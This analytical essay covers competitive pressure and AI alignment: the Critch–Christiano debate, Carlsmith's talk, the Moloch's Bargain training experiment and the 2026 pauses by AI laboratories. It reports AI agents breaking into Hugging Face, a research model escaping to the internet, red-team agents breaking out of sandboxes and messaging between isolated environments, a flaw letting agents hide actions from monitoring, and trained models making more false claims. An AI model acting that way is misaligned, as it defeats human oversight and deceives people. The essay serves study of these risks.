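### The decision an aligned chief executive would get wrong

In the comments beneath the essay, Christiano asked Critch to point to the decision that goes wrong. If a company's automated chief executive wanted what its shareholders want, Christiano argued, it would automate as thoroughly as its rivals, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently. It would also hand over the proceeds when shareholders asked. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as other machines work to secure electricity. And if it saw every company heading for a disaster, it would tell the board and help look for a way out.

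Critch answered that the board itself would give up control. In his scenario, board members at first meet the automated chief executive regularly and correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead because rival companies already have. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but no board can bring that about alone, and antitrust law makes agreements between competitors harder.

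Critch also objects to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He points out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Suppose each step in a chain of decisions preserves a fraction *a* of what people want. Then *n* steps preserve

$$a^{n},\qquad\text{for example}\qquad 0.9999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

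This assumes that errors pile up and nobody corrects them. A system that is close enough to what people want might help them find its remaining faults, so that it gets closer over time. Critch considers this possibility but doubts that a system could start very far off and still improve this way.

Christiano didn't accept that such a chief executive is only slightly misaligned. In his view, someone who takes your property, and gives it back only if you check on him every day, isn't working for you. He considers a system that keeps the board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants to be a central example of the problem alignment research exists to solve. He therefore reads the production web as a story about failed alignment, in which competition explains why people used the faulty systems so widely.

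One reader suggested that Critch and Christiano had different assumptions about how much correction the meetings would involve. In this view, if a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, the system was nearly aligned, and competition is to blame when the board drops the meetings. If the corrections take a large part of the effort that went into training the system, it was never close to aligned. The reader guessed that Christiano expects corrections to become much harder as systems become more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but still take too much time.

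The software company's experience gives Critch some support. Reading a pull request takes a tiny fraction of the work of training a model, yet the company still cut back on human review when it wanted more output. But its records don't show that it drifted from what its owners wanted.

### What it costs to keep human values

In his main argument, Christiano estimates that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If growth is simply proportional to saving, the loss is smaller, a little under a third, because your wealth grows about 6,900-fold (10,000 to the power 95/99). Taxes usually transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. Christiano concludes that a society could pay for rapidly rising living standards for everyone out of a small fraction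 of what it started with, and barely fall behind.

For the very long run, he cites Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, who imagined two civilisations racing to settle space. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other only wants to expand. Shulman argues that the first can expand just as fast and turn to its real purpose later. Its probes need enormous amounts of software and data anyway, so an instruction to create happy lives at the end might add a billionth to the data and slow the probes by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

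Shulman points out that the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the race ends before that small delay can add up. In an endless universe, the delay would eventually matter. One commenter agreed but noted that the plan takes a great deal of foresight and self-control, since the settlers must compete as hard as anyone for an extremely long time and then stop.

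Shulman's figure of a trillionth covers what a company gives up by carrying a goal, but not what it gives up by having people check whether a system still follows that goal. A company whose AI systems reliably keep to what the owners want can run them at full speed and lose almost nothing, but if people have to review the systems' decisions, each review causes a delay. Critch accepted that supporting people takes very few resources in the long run. He worried that in the early years, companies that care only about power might pull ahead before anyone had agreed to stop them.

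### How a gap in growth adds up

A simple calculation shows why the size of the advantage matters so much. Two groups start with equal wealth. One hands everything to AI and grows 10% a year, and the other keeps human supervision and grows 5%, both compounded continuously. If *g* is the gap between the growth rates and *t* the number of years, the supervised group's share of total wealth is

$$\frac{e^{0.05t}}{e^{0.05t}+e^{0.10t}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{gt}}$$

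After 50 years, the supervised group is about 12 times richer than it was, but its share has fallen from 50% to about 7.6%. If the gap in annual growth rates is only 0.1 percentage points, its share is still about 47.5% after 100 years.

| Gap in yearly growth | Share after 50 years | Share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| 1 point | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| 0.1 points | 48.8% | 47.5% |

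Critch's story works only if the gap is near the top of the table or lasts a very long time. Christiano expects a gap near the bottom of the table, or below it, as long as AI systems do what their owners want.

Being 12 times richer helps the supervised group buy anything that factories can make more of, but land and fresh water are limited. Total wealth in the example grows about 80-fold in 50 years. If the price of land rises in proportion, the group's wealth buys only about 15% of the land it could have bought at the start. People could therefore become much richer and still lose access to things they need, even if nobody steals from them. Those who already own land can keep it as long as courts still protect their ownership.

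### What could keep the gap small, and what could widen it

The most direct way to keep the gap small is to make oversight fast. If AI reviewers catch most faults and people look only at the most important decisions, supervision slows a company only slightly. Christiano's case for working on alignment also rests on keeping the gap small, because the better a system follows its owner's wishes without supervision, the less a company gives up by being careful.

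The careful group can also copy its rivals' inventions without copying their neglect of supervision. But Critch thinks copying can spread the problem. In his example, the cultures of two countries both want to preserve human values, but a faction in one comes to value efficient production above everything else. The faction makes its country more productive, in steps too small to alarm a regulator. The other country feels threatened and lets a similar faction grow. Its easiest way to gain influence is to invest in the companies that already seek nothing else, or to imitate them.

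Christiano asked why the faction would be more productive, since people who care about human welfare can also invest their money and wait. He credited Wei Dai with one possible answer, that groups with uniform values coordinate better. Researchers with the same aims can share their results freely, instead of holding them back and bargaining as researchers with different aims do. Christiano doubted that this describes the production web, where companies compete for profit. An American manufacturer that gave its best methods to a Chinese one would fall behind a manufacturer that sold them.

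Critch replied that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. He expects the parts of each company that are best at such deals to grow. He also expects them to be the parts that care least about people, because simple aims such as higher production are easier to bargain over than human values. That could happen, but his argument depends most on how much faster it would make a company grow, and he gives no estimate of that.

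Secure property limits the damage from any given gap in wealth. A group with 7.6% of the world's wealth can live very well if nobody can take it. Christiano thought war and seizure would change people's shares of wealth far more quickly than differences in saving do, so he would put the effort into treaties that prevent war and seizure. Countries that cut taxes to attract automated companies would widen the gap by ending the transfers that now help people who spend more.

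Shulman joined the exchange to argue that a few governments could also stop the race by agreement, because they have both the power and the motive. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce over 40% of the world's output. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than the threat of extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with one another. He expects their leaders would act if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. He added that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

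Another reader tried to describe a disaster that honest AI advisers would not prevent. In this scenario, governments hand military decisions to systems that have done well at other tasks. The systems make automatic threats, honestly predicting that these will deter an attack, but the threats set off a war. Shulman thought leaders were unlikely to place irreversible trust in such weak forecasters. The reader was less sure, since leaders might assume that a system better than they are at most things is also better at this kind of forecasting.

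Critch put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3%. Shulman thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, but probably wouldn't. Both gave these opinions in 2021, before any AI company had paused its work to wait for better safeguards. The pauses of 2026 are a first chance to see how competitors behave.

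They also disagreed about what researchers should do. Critch wanted more researchers to study bargaining and cooperation between AI systems, because he thought companies already had strong reasons to make their products obey them. Christiano and several readers replied that AI systems serving their owners well could help design the agreements. This is persuasive for agreements that can wait until such systems exist, but it doesn't help in the years before, when companies decide how carefully to build them.

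### Whether people can copy what power-seeking AI does

Christiano's confidence that careful groups can keep up goes back to *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposed there that whatever an AI with the wrong goals might do to influence the long-run future, people who start with similar resources could do something equivalent. They would end up with about as much flexible influence as the AI, which they could later use for whatever they turn out to want.

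The name comes from games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. The hope for AI rests on a similar argument. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with other goals controls 1%. If people formed 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, there would be no reason to expect the AI to end up with more than 1%.

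One of Wei Dai's objections in the comments on the post was that people care less about the distant future than an AI might, so they will spend resources that the AI saves. Christiano had called this a one-time advantage that leaves the basic argument intact. If two groups start with equal resources and one immediately spends half of its own, its share of the total drops to a third and stays there as long as both grow at the same rate. Dai answered that even one such loss could lose much of the future's potential value.

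He also saw a conflict between obedience and competitiveness. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes. One common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, and people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that the user wouldn't need to choose the strategy, and could give the AI an instruction as broad as making money and leaving the user in control of it. Dai thought this was much broader than the narrow, easily checked wishes that Christiano's safety argument had relied on elsewhere. Christiano said he meant what people would want on reflection, and the discussion moved on to what that phrase covers.

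Dai's objection matters for the size of the gap because a company can safely give broad instructions only to a system it trusts to interpret them well. Without that trust, it has to give narrower instructions and check the results, which is the slow supervision that Critch expects boards to abandon. Christiano himself added another exception: some people may hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

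### Values that are bad at competing

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for cases in which copying fails even if alignment works perfectly. He first distinguishes a worker from the values the worker serves. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. Similarly, human labour could become worthless without human values losing out, if AI systems competed on people's behalf. He thinks human labour will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything, so the future of human values depends on whether this arrangement can last.

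Carlsmith then distinguishes two kinds of harm from competition that he thinks people often confuse. The first occurs in an arms race, where both countries would rather spend less on weapons, so an agreement helps both. The second occurs when some competitors want exactly what the race produces. He imagines "locusts", agents that value growth and consuming resources for their own sake. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would agree not to burn galaxies for a slightly faster journey, since it needs the material for paperclips. Locusts would refuse that agreement because they want to burn the galaxies.

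Critch's story contains both kinds of harm. Boards that reluctantly cancel their meetings are in an arms race, and an enforceable agreement would solve their problem. Critch's research on bargaining could help them. A faction that values production above everything else is closer to the locusts and would have no reason to sign such an agreement. People would need either to grow faster than the faction or to have the power to restrain it.

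Carlsmith lists other ways in which good values could be a handicap:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny.
- People who care about human beings have fragile bodies to protect.
- Agents that don't mind if their values change can save the cost of preserving them.
- Some values may be easier to persuade others of.
- Agents that reflect less may act faster, even if they would regret the result.

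Several of these handicaps apply to ordinary companies. A firm that won't deceive its customers gives up some sales, and one that stops to think may lose a contract. Honest companies survive today despite these handicaps, partly because customers return to them and courts punish fraud. Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from history, because liberal societies have done well for only about a century, and that record covers few of the possible ways to organise a society.

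How much the locusts would win depends on whether a small defender can hold off a large attacker. A commenter on the talk gave perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, so that leaving locusts alone would lose about a fifth of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is less confident about how wars between galaxies would go. He believes the best futures would require some limits on competition, at least against values like the locusts', but he says the limits frighten him because an authority strong enough to prevent dangerous competitors from arising could become a tyranny, or stop all growth and discovery.

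### Language models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Experiments can show whether competitive pressure changes AI systems in the direction Critch fears. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to beat competitors at writing sales pitches for electronic products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates for office, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

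In each round, a model wrote two competing messages about the same thing. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on the messages and picked one. The researchers trained the model to write more like the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards they compared the trained model with the original and had GPT-4o check both models' messages for harmful content.

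The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
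| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised the number of deaths in a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist campaign rhetoric and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour also increased for both models. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

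The percentages in the paper's abstract sound more alarming because they are relative increases on mostly low rates. The abstract also combines numbers from different models. It pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, although Llama's own rise was larger, at 26.2%.

The low rates also limit how large Critch's gap can be in sales. After training, Llama made false claims in 2.6% of its sales pitches, while its win rate rose by 5.9 points. Even if every one of those pitches won only because of the false claim, they would explain less than half of the improvement, so most of it must have come from pitches in which GPT-4o found nothing false. A company that removed the false claims would keep most of its advantage, which supports Christiano's view. Politics may be different, because GPT-4o found populist rhetoric in about 30% of Qwen's campaign statements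 after training. That is easily enough to account for a gain of three points, so a candidate who avoided such rhetoric might be at a real disadvantage.

Critch can answer that competition made the models less honest even where dishonesty gained them little. Christiano can reply that a model which disobeys an instruction to tell the truth isn't aligned with its owner, so the fault lies in the training method. The experiment fits both accounts because it changes the competitive pressure and the models' obedience at the same time.

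El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches by Llama, and they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But these people only said which product they would be more likely to buy. They never received the products, so they couldn't return a watch case made of the wrong material or leave a bad review. The simulated markets also had no regulators, although American law forbids deceptive selling. Returns, bad reviews and fines would all make dishonesty less profitable.

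The winners in the experiment also didn't use their gains to grow, and that kind of growth is what drives the production web. To measure the gap that Critch and Christiano disagree about, researchers would have to let competing AI-run businesses reinvest their profits over many rounds, with customers who remember how each business treated them. They would then have to compare how much the businesses grow with and without human supervision.

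## The AI laboratories' pauses of 2026: whether competitors can slow down

Critch and Christiano were arguing about automated companies that don't exist yet, but the companies that build AI already compete hard. In 2026 some of them paused some of their own work for safety reasons. The work they stopped and their rivals' actions in the meantime are early evidence on whether competitors can slow down.

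### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, because both have time to make their systems safer. If both race, each gets 1. A company that pauses alone falls behind and gets 0. The result depends on how much its rival gains by racing alone.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
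|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| One pauses, the other races | 0 for the pauser, 4 for the racer | 0 for the pauser, 2 for the racer |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing always pays. It earns 4 rather than 3 against a rival that pauses, and 1 rather than 0 against a rival that races. Both companies race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. In the assurance game, a company does better to pause if its rival pauses, so it races only when it doubts that the rival will. If *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing pays when

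$$3p > 2p + (1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With two companies, each therefore needs only slightly better than even odds that the other will pause. A larger group needs much more trust if one company that keeps racing can spoil the pause. In a group of six that decide independently, pausing is worthwhile for a company only if each of the other five is about 87% likely to pause (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5).

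The value people assign to racing alone depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Those who expect the winner to gain lasting power over everyone else will put it at 4 or more, while those who expect a reckless winner to lose control of its own systems will put it at 2 or less.

### Promises before the first pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise to pause applied regardless of what its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, matched each level of AI capability with a set of protections. The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, dropped that promise. According to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company argued that if one developer paused and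 others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

This reasoning holds in both games, since pausing alone earns 0 and racing against a racer earns 1, so it doesn't show which game Anthropic thought it was playing. But the change reduced trust. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders took it as a broken commitment, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

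In June, Anthropic instead said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. A company in an assurance game would make this conditional offer, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which gains when its rival pauses (4 rather than 1) whether or not it means to pause itself. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the offer as one that Anthropic would never have to honour, since some rival would always refuse.

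In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading laboratories signed their own open letter in favour of "pacing the frontier".

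### The August pauses

OpenAI first responded by stopping its best models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards) for the latest models the company meant to release. Its reasons were the attack and signs that its coming model Astra might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

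During OpenAI's pause, smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on August 18. Astra reached its first users in early September. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

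Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a caution flag in Formula 1, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. He added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. Each had stopped for its own reasons and could restart at any time.

OpenAI's new monitoring may put it at a greater disadvantage than the pause. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the work it covers. A two-week pause ends, but a company needs this extra computation for as long as it monitors its models, and a rival that doesn't monitor can use the same computation for research. The estimate is a rough measure of the burden of supervision that Critch and Christiano disagreed about, though it covers only computation and not the time people spend responding to alerts.

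### September: general agreement and a second pause

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry slow down. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one in July, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. But he said pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

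Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators about the same access as employees. They would then agree on safety standards and limits with other companies in democratic countries. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one that doesn't depend on anyone else.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety concerns (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, 2026). On his view, each company can decide for itself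 when to wait, without having to trust a rival.

Donald Trump rejected the proposal, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That statement is close to a definition of the prisoner's dilemma. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Two governments that see the race this way could undo an agreement among American companies, even if every company wanted to keep it.

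OpenAI paused again after a research model escaped on September 20, using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and its internal use of them, and restarted both on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. Some reached the live internet, and some found ways to send messages between environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI repaired these flaws before it resumed training.

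No rival is known to have joined the pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into it. The company had already finished training the model, so the release doesn't show that it sped up its research, but it didn't hold back a product while its main competitor was paused.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that the company had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November. Customers waited weeks longer for a new Astra model, and in the meantime Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos.

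On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could help verify a pause, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain as a fix for a specific problem. On November 30, Amodei (2026) described several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and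 that he would extend it if the company's security and alignment work weren't ready. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety research.

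The six-week delay may slow AI progress less than the 14-day wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that stopping the most expensive stage of training is a poor measure of how much a company has slowed down.

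A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. The limits were meant for later, and Altman and Brockman didn't match Anthropic's delay.

### Why a company would pause alone

Pausing alone is the worst result in both games. OpenAI and Anthropic did it anyway, so their payoffs must have been different from those in either game.

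The likeliest difference is that the games leave out the harm a company does to itself by carrying on. OpenAI had reason to fear another break-in, lawsuits, stolen models and angry customers. Let *L* be the expected cost of such harm to a company that keeps racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, pausing is now better whatever the rival does if

$$3 > 4-L\quad\text{and}\quad 0 > 1-L$$

Both conditions reduce to *L* > 1. In the assurance game, pausing is already better against a rival that pauses, and it is better against a rival that races only if *L* > 1. A company that is worried enough about itself will therefore pause even if it doesn't trust its rivals. Once it repairs the fault, *L* drops below 1 and the company goes back to racing.

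OpenAI's two pauses fit this description well. Each followed a failure and ended once the company was satisfied with its repairs. Such pauses are useful, but they protect the public only to the extent that the company expects to pay for the damage. A risk that falls mainly on other people, or that no incident has yet made obvious, isn't included in *L*.

Amodei believes that ordinary market pressure can put careless companies at a disadvantage. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and draws others into both races. He argues that copying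 the industry's best practice won't save anyone if that practice still isn't good enough.

### What the companies gave up

The best evidence that a company will sacrifice a real competitive advantage is Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic began its longest delay in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. Outsiders have only his word for the size of the lead, but the four-month delay was far longer than any of the later pauses.

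Those later pauses did little visible damage to business. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September, Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The November sale raised a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate rose from over $40 billion to nearly $70 billion between mid-August and late September, if an Axios report based on unnamed sources is right. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its training delay made headlines. An index provider was adding the stock that day, so the rise may have been unrelated to the delay, but investors showed no sign of alarm.

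An optimist can conclude that caution hurts the companies' competitive position less than they feared in February, while a pessimist can reply that they have paused only when doing so would hurt it little. Both are right about 2026. The companies talk as if they were in an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. Nobody has tested whether they are, because no company has had to choose between a long pause and its place among the leaders. The November delay is the closest to such a test, since no incident forced it, and it will be better evidence if Anthropic extends it while a rival pulls ahead.

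### Whether a rival could check

In an assurance game, a company has to know that the others have paused, which it couldn't have known for most of the pauses of 2026. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, so the restart was secret for about twice as long as the pause had lasted. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, as Tech Trenches observes, and outsiders may not see the run begin either. Anthropic mentioned the delay in its share prospectus on October 26, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but competitors still can't check the dates.

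Fast detection would help even in a prisoner's dilemma repeated weekly. Compared with a joint pause, a company that secretly races while its rival pauses gains 1 point a week, then loses 2 points a week once the rival finds out and races too. If detection takes four weeks, two weeks of retaliation cancel the gain. If detection takes six months, canceling it takes three months of retaliation, and by then the cheater may have a lead that nobody can close.

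Evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten that delay, and Anthropic has started working with some. But their first results show that the job is hard. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

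Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection is strong if the evaluators are supposed to make a company behave, but weaker if they only have to tell rivals the truth, since in an assurance game the rivals would respond on their own. Even then, the evaluators must be free to publish their findings, and a company that invited them in can also ask them to leave.

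Evaluators could probably tell whether a huge training run was under way, but if Lifland is right, the smaller experiments that continue during a pause matter more, so evaluators would have to check those too. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

OpenAI has suggested a measure that wouldn't require anyone to watch individual experiments. In November it published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It proposed common limits on this loss that no laboratory would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's figures in reply. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning,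 the stage OpenAI stopped in August and September, so OpenAI's loss figures would have shown neither pause.

### Whether rivals may agree

American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to a pause, even if they trust one another. Courts normally condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had a good purpose, and Felstead points out that a joint pause looks like such a deal. A company that pauses by itself runs little risk, because it has made no agreement. The risk grows when companies commit themselves, notify one another, verify compliance and punish whoever cheats, because the steps that would make a pause hold would also be evidence against them in court.

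Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. Felstead cites the case of an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. He thinks judges might look more favourably on a monitored pause that only a failed safety test can trigger, especially if each company signed a separate contract with an independent auditor. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

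Amodei wants the government to remove this obstacle. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Companies don't need one to adopt evaluators and monitoring, which each can do by itself, but they do need one for a binding joint pause. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reported. Felstead's simplest remedy is a law requiring every developer to stop at the same point, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

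## AI as normal technology: whether institutions can keep pace

If a law made every developer stop at the same point, companies would not need to trust one another, but such laws usually take years. Narayanan and Kapoor think society has that much time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that AI changes society only as fast as people put it to use. They expect adoption to take decades even if research continues at full speed.

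Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the Industrial Revolution, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, whose effects were large and often surprising.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products, such as coding agents. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which can require new job descriptions, habits and laws. A hospital, for example, still needs time to decide who is responsible for a language model's mistakes, even though a better model may be released suddenly.

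"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nearly all of AI's benefits and harms come from its use. A model that stays in the laboratory can't treat or misdiagnose patients. The paper therefore suggests that people who worry about safety should watch how quickly organisations hand consequential work to AI, and that there are many chances to intervene before that happens.

The main historical evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they put motors where the work was and rearranged the building around the production line, which also meant training and managing workers differently. This took about 40 years from Edison's first central power station.

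Technologies can develop more slowly when their mistakes are harmful, as self-driving cars have. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours because losing a game harms no one. Cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more places and collect more data. This process has taken more than two decades because developers had to make the cars safe enough for each new kind of road before they could learn from driving on it.

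The third case is a tool from the medical records software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which physicians do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite such failures to explain why most programs that predict how individuals will behave, for courts or insurers, still use simple statistical methods that are decades old.

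The sepsis case also counts against them. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the tool when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it independently on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It raised alerts for 18% of patients, but only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Hospitals had adopted an unreliable tool for detecting a life-threatening condition without waiting for an outside test, perhaps because it came with software they already had.

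### Work that consists of controlling AI

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They compare this with the change in factory work from making things by hand to running machines. Besides driving, a truck driver inspects the vehicle, secures the load and deals with customers, so software that drives on motorways would take over only part of the job.

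"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if a company requires people to approve every decision, the reviewers will end up approving decisions without checking them, or the company will lose to a less careful rival. The paper favors methods that engineers already use for other dangerous systems. An operator can limit the software's access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when a measurement crosses a limit.

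Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. The software company that doubled its engineers' output is an early test. Its staff did more supervision than before, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But they also let through far more changes without review, and the company saw no sudden drop in quality that might have made it reverse course.

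### Regulation and resilience

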